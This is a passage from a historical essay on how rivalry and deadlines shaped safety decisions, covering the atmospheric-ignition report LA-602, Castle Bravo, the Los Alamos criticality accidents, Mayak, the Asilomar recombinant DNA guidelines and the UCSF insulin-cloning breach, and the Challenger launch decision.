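The air would lose energy faster than its reactions produced it at every temperature considered, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The heated region would also have to be a sphere at least 57 metres or so in radius to keep the energy its reactions released. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of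 plutonium. Hot electrons in a fireball of that size would also lose energy by colliding with light, making it even harder for the reaction to spread.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide contamination. It asked for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. One of the experimenters recalled that, for security reasons, nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered.

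Before the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that a bomb exploding underwater might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee everything that might happen in new territory, and that the case for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. LA-602 can only partly answer this objection, because pessimistic assumptions and safety factors protect against getting a known process wrong, but not against a process that nobody has thought of.

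### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, its designers had predicted 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), counts about 665 island residents overexposed to radiation.

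Shrimp's fuel contained two kinds of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. In the usual explanation, the designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons made tritium from it too, and the extra fuel doubled the yield.

The story is plausible because scientists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that a paper published on the day of the test put one channel of the reaction at about 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). By July, Los Alamos had raised its estimate to 325, close to the modern figure of 302. But when Bates, Chadwick and their colleagues simulated Bravo with modern codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Scientists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory,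 ran their own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick therefore call the lithium-7 explanation false. They suspect some other weakness in the calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme pressure, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders can't run weapons codes to check, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than the lithium-7 story, which rests mostly on its fit with the dates.

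The 15-megaton yield was not a complete surprise either. William Ogle, who led the scientific group at the test, had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. On 18 February they sent him a figure of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but thought he should allow for in his safety plans. Under the test organisation's rules, planners protected equipment against the most likely yield and people against the largest possible one. Ogle had already been using a higher limit of his own to decide how far away aircraft should stay, which Kunkle and Ristvet believe may have prevented immediate deaths.

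The islanders had no such protection, because the planners misjudged the fallout. They had mapped a wedge-shaped danger zone 500 miles downwind that was not supposed to include inhabited islands. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind. The weather officers objected that the important high-level winds had differed from their forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within normal error, though in the wrong direction. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield. A later 7-megaton test, Union, produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. Bravo also stood on a reef, so it threw up heavy coral particles that fell back quickly. The organisers knew that firing from a barge in deep water would reduce local fallout, and they fired four of the six tests in the series that way, but they wanted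 Bravo on land so that they could measure it in detail. Kunkle and Ristvet both worked for agencies with a stake in the story, but their account is unflattering to the planners, because they attribute the fallout to a choice to accept more of it for better data rather than to an unforeseeable physics error.

The designers' best estimate for Bravo was wrong by a factor of more than two. An error that large in LA-602 would have eliminated its margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but not the much wider margin at the temperatures real bombs produce. In both cases, the experts' best estimate deserved less trust than the limit they reached by assuming the worst, and somebody had to ask for that limit. The Bravo planners had such a limit for the yield but lacked a good enough one for the fallout.

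### Daghlian and Slotin

Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the Castle tests, had survived one of the bomb project's worst accidents eight years earlier. Scientists at Los Alamos needed to know how much plutonium makes a critical mass, the amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and they did the experiments largely by hand. They gradually built a reflector around a ball of plutonium to bounce escaping neutrons back into the metal, and watched counters to see how close the plutonium was to going critical.

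Everyone involved in the criticality experiments knew they were dangerous. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) reports that Fermi warned Slotin, a physicist who specialised in them, that he would be "dead within a year" if he continued. In a related experiment called the Dragon, researchers sheltered behind concrete blocks while they dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a ring of uranium compound. *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes two Dragon runs that gave larger bursts than expected. Slotin and his colleague Harry Daghlian had both worked on the Dragon, so they had seen an experiment done with at least crude protection.

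On the night of 21 August 1945, Daghlian was working alone to finish an experiment he had started earlier that day, according to Malenfant. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core when he dropped one, and the core briefly went critical. He died nearly a month later. The laboratory then banned people from doing hazardous experiments alone, but allowed assembly by hand to continue.

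On 21 May 1946, nine months after Daghlian's accident, Slotin was working with the same core when Graves, who was due to take over some of the experiments, asked him for a demonstration. Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". Raemer Schreiber, a physicist working in the same room, joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour. Slotin lowered a hollow beryllium hemisphere over the core, keeping it slightly open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, Schreiber saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat, and Slotin knocked the hemisphere away. The accident exposed eight people to radiation, and Slotin died nine days later.

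A week after the accident, Schreiber wrote that Slotin was not guilty of criminal negligence, because the monitors were running, Slotin had provided wedges as a safety device, and the observers had accepted the procedure by keeping quiet. Malenfant, writing fifty years later, was much harsher. He criticised the cluttered room and the unplanned experiment, and thought that familiarity had bred contempt for the hazard. He also blamed management for failing to require proper controls after the Dragon bursts and Daghlian's death. Hindsight makes that verdict easier, but the criticism of management is hard to avoid. The ban on solo work after Daghlian's death meant that other people would be present, but it left the experimenter just as close to the core.

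After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped assembly by hand and later built a facility for remote control. In his history of the subject in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Hugh Paxton attributes the manual experiments to wartime urgency. That probably explains why they began, but it does not explain either death very well. Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, and on the day of Slotin's the men were checking parts for the peacetime tests at Bikini. Paxton also describes people being careful while in a hurry. Engineers designed the wartime fuel processing plant at Hanford, in Washington state, before they had the critical-mass data they needed, but they designed it generously enough for staff to run it conservatively until the data arrived.

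### The race with Germany

The bomb project's founders believed they were racing Germany. German scientists had started early, but by 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, largely for practical reasons, according to Inside Science. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued with small reactor experiments. Their last reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany, never sustained a chain reaction.

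The Allies did not know this in 1942. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American one, wanted firmer evidence. In November 1944 an American mission called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. According to a history republished by the Veterans Breakfast Club, an American group that collects veterans' stories, officials sometimes stressed the early fear of the Nazis because it was easier to justify than the later stages of the project.

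Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. By his account in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he asked for permission to go home as soon as he heard. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. The authorities asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure could hardly start a debate. He thought most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers.

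Oppenheimer later testified that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The bomb project had started because of competition with Germany, but by 1945 the need to prepare a test and finish the war was enough to keep its scientists hurrying without a rival.

### The protests at Chicago

Opposition was strongest at the Chicago laboratory, where scientists had finished most of their wartime work and had more time to think. In the spring Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. According to the Nuclear Museum, Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman.

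In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck, with Szilard as a member, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Its main concern was an arms race after the war, which it proposed to prevent through international control of nuclear weapons. It argued that America could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for such control.

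Szilard then drafted a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July and signed by 70 people at Chicago, asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. If both conditions were met, it still asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities. It did not reach Truman before the bombs fell.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll 150 of its scientists that month on how to use the bomb against Japan. Compton and Daniels published the results in 1948.

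| Option (shortened) | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
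| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends on what "a military demonstration in Japan" means. If it means dropping a bomb on a Japanese military target, 61% of the scientists accepted some kind of attack. Compton took the vote as support for military use. But the option also offered Japan a chance to surrender before "full use", so voters presumably had in mind something less than destroying a city. If their votes count as votes for holding back, 85% of the scientists opposed using the bomb at once in the most effective way. The poll results don't show which reading is right, though very few of the scientists wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it in the war at all.

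Other scientists replied that the war was a reason to go on. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who advised the government as a panel, reported in June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They admitted that they had no special competence in political or military questions. Supporters of using the bomb also asked how the country could withhold it from its soldiers when each month of fighting killed more of them and an invasion of Japan was planned for November.

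This was a serious argument even without a race to build the bomb, because delay meant more deaths whether or not another country was working on one. It was weaker as an answer to Franck, whose committee was also asking about the lives at stake in later wars. The two sides mostly agreed about what the bomb could do, but disagreed about which deaths to count and whether a demonstration would work.

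### Mayak

The race that Franck's committee predicted began almost immediately. The Soviet Union built its first plutonium works, later called Mayak, in the southern Urals. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In January 1949 corroding tubes forced the operators to shut the reactor down. Discharging the fuel by the normal route would have damaged the uranium, and they had no second load. Participants later described how the project's leaders chose to have workers pull the irradiated fuel out from above so that it could be reused. This exposed the workers to heavy radiation, but the alternative was a long delay.

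The managers knew that radiation was dangerous. In 1948 they set a limit of about 0.3 sieverts a year, similar to the American limit of 1934. Soviet nuclear officials published the actual doses in 1990. Reactor workers received an average of about 0.94 sieverts in 1949, three times the limit. At the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, the average reached about 1.13 sieverts in 1951. The present international limit is 0.02 sieverts a year, averaged over five years.

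Later studies followed the workers for decades. *Cardiovascular Diseases in the Mayak Worker Cohort* (Azizova et al., 2010) covered 12,210 people first hired between 1948 and 1958. Over their careers, the men received an average gamma-ray dose of 0.91 grays and the women 0.65. (For gamma rays, a gray is equivalent to a sievert.) When the researchers included everyone hired up to 1982, the averages fell to 0.54 and 0.44, so the later recruits must have received far less. *Lung, Liver and Bone Cancer Mortality in Mayak Workers* (Sokolnikov et al., 2008) followed 17,740 people to the end of 2003 and attributed 239 of the 786 deaths from those three cancers, or 30%, to plutonium.

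The timing of the doses fits the idea that haste caused them, and the 1949 decision about the fuel supports it more directly. But the separation plant's worst year came two years after the first Soviet bomb, so the rush to build that bomb cannot be the whole explanation, although the two countries were still competing to build up their stockpiles. The Americans also built Hanford in a hurry, during a war and while they still feared a German bomb, yet its workers averaged only about 0.03 sieverts over their careers. That average includes many employees who rarely went near plutonium, but their inclusion could not explain a gap of this size. Pressure from a rival may have been necessary for the high doses at Mayak, but it was not sufficient, since Hanford's managers faced similar pressure and kept doses much lower. They had more uranium and more money, and they did not answer to Lavrentiy Beria,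 the secret police chief who oversaw the Soviet project.

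## Recombinant DNA and the insulin race, 1973 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move a gene from one organism into another that could never have acquired it by breeding. They used a bacterial enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves a few unpaired bases at each cut end. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford University, and her colleague Ronald Davis found that these ends stick to each other whatever species the DNA comes from. A second enzyme then seals the join. If one of the pieces is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, the bacteria copy the foreign gene too, which biologists call cloning the gene.

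In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made recombinant DNA with genes from bacteria. Soon afterwards, they and their colleagues used genes from a toad. Cohen explains in *The Manipulation of Genes* that they named the hybrid molecules DNA chimeras, after the mythical beast that was part lion, part goat and part serpent.

### The experiment that Mertz gave up

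The first alarm had come two years earlier, over an experiment that Mertz planned but never carried out. Berg's laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz meant to join its genes to a plasmid and grow them in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how she mentioned the plan in June 1971 on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, near New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer gene might escape and spread among people, and telephoned Berg to ask him to stop.

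Mertz had heard lectures on the misuse of genetic engineering and already worried about where the field might lead, but she had not seriously considered that her own bacteria might make someone ill until Pollack raised the possibility. Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz dropped the project, and that winter Berg suspended this line of work in his laboratory. At a meeting in 1972, someone asked Mertz whether she had put her latest hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, and she replied that she had sterilised it instead.

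In January 1973 Berg chaired a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. He told the participants that carrying on without serious precautions would be like playing Russian roulette with other people's health. Francis Black of Yale replied that precautions took time and money, and that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. The two men agreed that the work was hazardous but disagreed about how much risk it justified. Berg later had his own staff tested and found that all of them had antibodies to SV40, which showed that they had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

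Berg lost the lead because of his restraint, but the people who overtook him used safer material. John Morrow, another of his students, supplied the toad DNA for the experiment with Cohen and Boyer. Morrow had chosen toad genes partly because they seemed much less likely to worry anyone than a tumour virus. Berg learned of the experiment only when it was finished. He was upset, though he later called it "the first real notion of cloning".

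### The Berg letter

Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. Participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote on their behalf that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed the letter that September. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself, as Mertz had planned to do. They urged caution, but not a halt, in cloning animal DNA, because it might contain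 sequences related to tumour viruses. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their request would hold back good experiments.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in science and reports that everyone observed it. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for America's bioethics commission, also knows of no violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret violation could have gone unnoticed, but anyone who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it.

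Berg had several advantages over Szilard, who had failed to get a similar agreement from physicists in 1939. The eleven people who signed Berg's letter included Boyer, Cohen, Davis and other leaders of the field, so the scientists most likely to win the race were promising to wait too. They asked for a delay of months and left most research in the field unrestricted. Yi also points out that few scientists yet understood the technique's commercial value.

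Cohen filed an invention disclosure with Stanford in June 1974, a month before the moratorium letter appeared, and the university applied for a patent in November, during the moratorium. The letter's signatories had agreed to defer experiments, but the agreement did not prevent them from seeking patents. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks. Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing, argued that the university could use its patent to prevent misuse, though he conceded that the main safeguard was the good conduct of scientists.

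### How Asilomar argued

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, about 60 came from outside the United States, and 16 were reporters who had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

Nobody at Asilomar could say how dangerous the experiments were. The organisers' published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), proposed that scientists estimate each experiment's risk from what they knew of the organisms involved and match the containment to that estimate, rather than judge the safety of the whole field. Containment would be partly physical, such as safety cabinets and restricted access, and partly biological, using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory and plasmids that do not readily pass between bacteria. Weakened bacteria are a useful backup to a cabinet because they protect people even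 when a technician spills them. Precautions would start out strict, and scientists would relax them as evidence came in. A few experiments, including the cloning of genes from highly dangerous microbes, would have to wait.

Estimating the risk was the weak step, because the scientists doing it had no measurements and were judging their own work and their rivals'. Berg later recalled that scientists at the meeting readily acknowledged the risks in other people's experiments but seldom in their own. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, complained that virologists had dominated the discussion and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied bacteria. Both remarks suggest that a mixed group judges hazards better than any one speciality would.

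NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules on the day the meeting ended. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three levels of biological containment.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with good working habits |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; cabinets for work that throws off a lot of droplets |
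| P3 | Air pressure below that of the corridor, so that air flows inwards; cabinets for all open handling |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets and sterilised waste |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which survives poorly in the gut |
| EK2 | A further weakened strain, in which no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the cloned DNA going in nature |
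| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals and people |

Researchers needed to meet both a physical containment level (P) and a biological one (EK). Experiments with rat DNA required P3 with EK2. Those with human DNA required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, but no EK3 system existed yet.

The protection from the two barriers multiplies. If someone spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, the standard implies that about ten could pass on the cloned DNA outside the laboratory, and a P3 room would probably stop most of those. This holds only if the barriers fail independently, and a careless laboratory might both leave the cabinet open and let a hardier strain contaminate its cultures.

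### The uncertified plasmid

People with diabetes were then injecting insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might make human insulin cheaply and in bulk. Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard and the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman at UCSF set out to do this, as did Boyer, who founded the company Genentech in 1976 with the investor Robert Swanson.

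Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, questions whether "race" is the right word for the insulin contest. Gilbert and Rutter told him that insulin was one application of their wider research, and they also had students to train, whereas Genentech would go bankrupt if it failed. This distinction holds for the heads of laboratories, but the younger scientists seem to have felt they were racing. A writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory reported intense competition over the gene, and thought it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

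Under those rules, scientists could put mammalian DNA only into plasmids that the NIH director had certified. At the start of January 1977 there were two, both awkward to use. Boyer's laboratory had built a better one, pBR322, which its designers also expected to be safer because it was less likely to move between bacteria. In mid-January the advisory committee provisionally approved it but wanted more data before certification. Boyer phoned the news from Miami to a colleague, who phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich took "approved" to mean that he could begin. He told Rutter, who agreed without checking.

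At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that pBR322 was not certified. They made no new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had until 3 March. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman plainly that the plasmid could not be used. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

Goodman approached the drug company Eli Lilly on 9 March and met Genentech on the 12th. His notes of a call to Genentech on the 15th read: "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved." By the 19th Rutter had telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director, and according to Rutter, they decided to have the clones destroyed and make no formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria but kept purified DNA from them. NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the group sent *Science*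 a paper in which they said they had used pMB9, and in May they announced their success to the press without mentioning the breach.

UCSF's own safety committee heard only rumours from a technician. NIH's recombinant DNA office found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned. His article of 30 September quoted David Martin, who had chaired the UCSF committee, complaining of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". Senators questioned Rutter and Boyer that November. Rutter denied that commercial interests had spurred the work.

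In 1995 a federal judge did not believe him. The University of California had sued Lilly over its insulin patents, and the trial brought out the laboratory notebooks and two registered letters in which Rutter and Goodman told each other that they were keeping the DNA. In the judgment, much of which Cook-Deegan reprints, the judge found that the group had knowingly broken the rules after 4 February, that it had kept using the results because of commercial interests, and that the sequences in *Science* came from the pBR322 clones. The main expert on the source of the sequences was Gilbert, who had been racing UCSF for the gene. But Ullrich and an expert for the university agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance.

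An appeal court lifted the penalty. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used", but held that neither naming the wrong plasmid nor breaching the safety rules would have mattered to a patent examiner. The trial judge had said nobody could know whether the university would have filed first if it had followed the rules that bound its competitors. Lourie dismissed this as speculation. The patent claims at issue from the rat work still failed, because the application did not describe the human gene.

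So rivalry did make researchers at UCSF less willing to follow the rules, at least after 4 February, but it is much harder to show that it made anyone less safe. Falkow's tests in May 1977 found that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. The pMB9 experiments that replaced Ullrich's were technically riskier. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the breach had created no hazard. Ullrich could not have known this for certain in February, though, and if each laboratory could waive the rule whenever it felt confident, the rule would not restrain its rivals either.

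Cook-Deegan blames the trouble partly on the difference in pace between the committee, which met every three months, and the laboratories, which competed hour by hour. NIH's overworked office often passed on the committee's decisions by telephone. NIH also had reason to fear a scandal, because Congress was considering laws on recombinant DNA that spring and the NIH director was trying to keep regulation flexible. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach might have led to stricter legislation.

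### Harvard's detour and Genentech's short cut

Gilbert's group had more rules to follow. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, had suspended the riskier recombinant DNA work in 1976 and lifted the ban only in early 1977, after a citizens' panel had studied the question. Gilbert also needed a P4 laboratory, which Stern likens to a military germ warfare facility, to clone the human gene. In 1978 his team took its material to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, but rat DNA had contaminated the samples and the team cloned the rat gene again.

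Boyer wanted to avoid P4. The guidelines were strict about natural DNA because a piece cut from a human or animal chromosome might carry something unknown, such as a dormant virus. A gene that chemists assemble one letter at a time contains only the letters they put in, so Genentech hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital, near Los Angeles, to make genes this way. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

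They practised on somatostatin, a much smaller hormone, and had bacteria making it by late 1977. Human insulin consists of two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids. The team made a gene for each, grew the chains in separate bacteria and then joined them. Genentech announced its success on 6 September 1978 and signed a contract with Lilly. Four countries approved the product in 1982, and Irving Johnson of Lilly called it the first commercial health care product of recombinant DNA technology.

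Yi argues that someone else might have won if Asilomar had never happened. That is plausible, since the P4 requirement delayed Genentech's main rivals and did not apply to Genentech. But Genentech also had fewer distractions, and building the gene chemically spared it the work of finding the natural one. The rules may only have led it sooner to a method that had other advantages. Either way, the guidelines changed the competition by letting a firm move faster if it removed the suspected hazard.

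Most researchers followed the guidelines, including those at private firms, which had no legal duty to do so. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School said the dangers were imaginary, but investigators who looked into an accusation against him in 1977 found that his laboratory had complied. Cook-Deegan records one deliberate breach. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad blood cells treated with recombinant DNA, which he had promised not to use. Cline had earlier resisted sending his plans to outside experts because he did not want competitors to see them. Four experts eventually read the plans, and all of them thought the experiment premature. Cline lost his post as head of department and several grants.

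### Loosening the rules

Evidence on the risk arrived quickly. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections agreed that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic strain, because causing disease takes many genes working together. Other researchers showed that bacteria exchange genes with foreign organisms in nature, which made the laboratory hybrids less novel than people had supposed. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a natural animal gene would seldom work in a bacterium by accident.

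Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the original fear almost directly. Under P4 conditions, their team put the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12. Polyoma infects mice extremely easily, but bacteria carrying one copy of its genes infected none, whether the mice swallowed the bacteria or were injected with them. Some other constructs did infect mice after injection, but far less readily than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in late 1978, and by 1982 it had exempted most work with K-12 or allowed it at the lowest containment level.

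### The critics

Biologists have treated Asilomar as a model for later moratoria, but it had critics from the start, many of whom objected that scientists were judging themselves. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted the public to share in decisions about genetic engineering, but left him out. Roy Curtiss, who developed the weakened bacteria, told NIH in 1976 that people who did such experiments might seem to have an interest in the rules, and he asked for wider advice. Defenders usually reply that nobody else understood the experiments well enough. NIH partly accepted the criticism when it added people from outside science to its committee, and Cook-Deegan counts that change among the reasons Congress lost interest in legislating.

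David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, because he thought they would obscure the technical questions. This was defensible, since the meeting had three and a half days to replace a moratorium. However, containment does not stop a government that wants a dangerous organism, and the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Yi counts commerce as another omission, since the patent application had already been filed and the organisers did not put it on the agenda.

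The most common complaint among biologists was that the hazard never appeared. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, soon regretted it as a fuss over nothing. Cook-Deegan agrees that the feared dangers have not proved substantial and thinks rigid laws would have been a serious mistake, but he regards the flexible guidelines as a success. The good record of the late 1970s is poor evidence for Watson's view, because scientists were using weakened bacteria and safety cabinets. Better evidence came in the following decades, when laboratories all over the world cloned genes under much lighter rules without the epidemic that Pollack feared, but nobody had that evidence in 1974. The precautions delayed two types of experiment by about seven months and inconvenienced many others for several years, and they gave protection against a danger that Berg and his colleagues could not measure when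 they asked for them.

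## Measuring what deadlines and rivals do to care, 1986 to 2025

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its builders had gone ahead with the launch despite a warning from their own engineers, and the accident is still a standard example of how pressure affects safety. But like the insulin race, it is a single case, and nobody can rerun it without the pressure to see whether people would have taken more care. Economists have tried to get round this problem by comparing many laboratories, garages, reactors and airlines that face different amounts of competition.

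### The Challenger seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. Technicians who took apart boosters from earlier flights sometimes found that gas had scorched or eroded the rings. Some of the worst damage occurred on the coldest of these flights, in January 1985, when the joints were at about 12°C at launch. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap.

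Freezing temperatures were forecast in Florida for the night of 27 January 1986. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 12°C. NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. During a break for Thiokol's staff to talk privately, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company's managers then withdrew the advice over their engineers' objections.

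The engineers who argued against launching Challenger had a good case but presented it badly. They showed only the flights with damaged O-rings, which included a warm launch as well as the cold one, so damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches with joints at 17°C or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 19°C or above.

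In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

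Feynman also objected to how officials had reasoned about the rings. On one flight gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so its appearance meant that they did not understand the joint. NASA's safety factor measured only how far a fault had gone on an earlier flight, whereas the physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had calculated theirs from pessimistic assumptions.

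### Normal damage

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the acceptance of damaged seals as a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat departures from a design's predictions as normal. When damage first appeared in 1981, engineers analysed it, decided that the joint would still hold, and accepted a small amount of erosion. The next safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement. When worse damage appeared, they did the same and accepted a little more. Warnings could be months apart, with undamaged flights in between, so the people involved never saw them together as investigators later did.

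The rival explanation is that managers knew they were risking lives and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. NASA had promised far more flights than it could manage, and the commission found that this put heavy pressure on its staff. Vaughan accepted that the pressure was real, but thought it shaped what people regarded as sound engineering rather than leading them to consciously trade safety for time. Her best evidence is that managers followed NASA's procedures, and that Thiokol's engineers, including some who opposed this launch, had earlier agreed that the damage was an acceptable risk.

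Feynman's comments support both explanations. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he believed NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense, and he compared its conduct to Russian roulette. But Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* also quotes him as saying that officials had "fooled themselves", which is close to Vaughan's view.

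Vaughan's account is convincing for the years before 1986 but less so for the evening before the launch, when managers heard the objection and overruled it. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing that the seals could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. The disagreement matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter a manager who knows he is gambling but will do little to deter one who believes the launch is safe.

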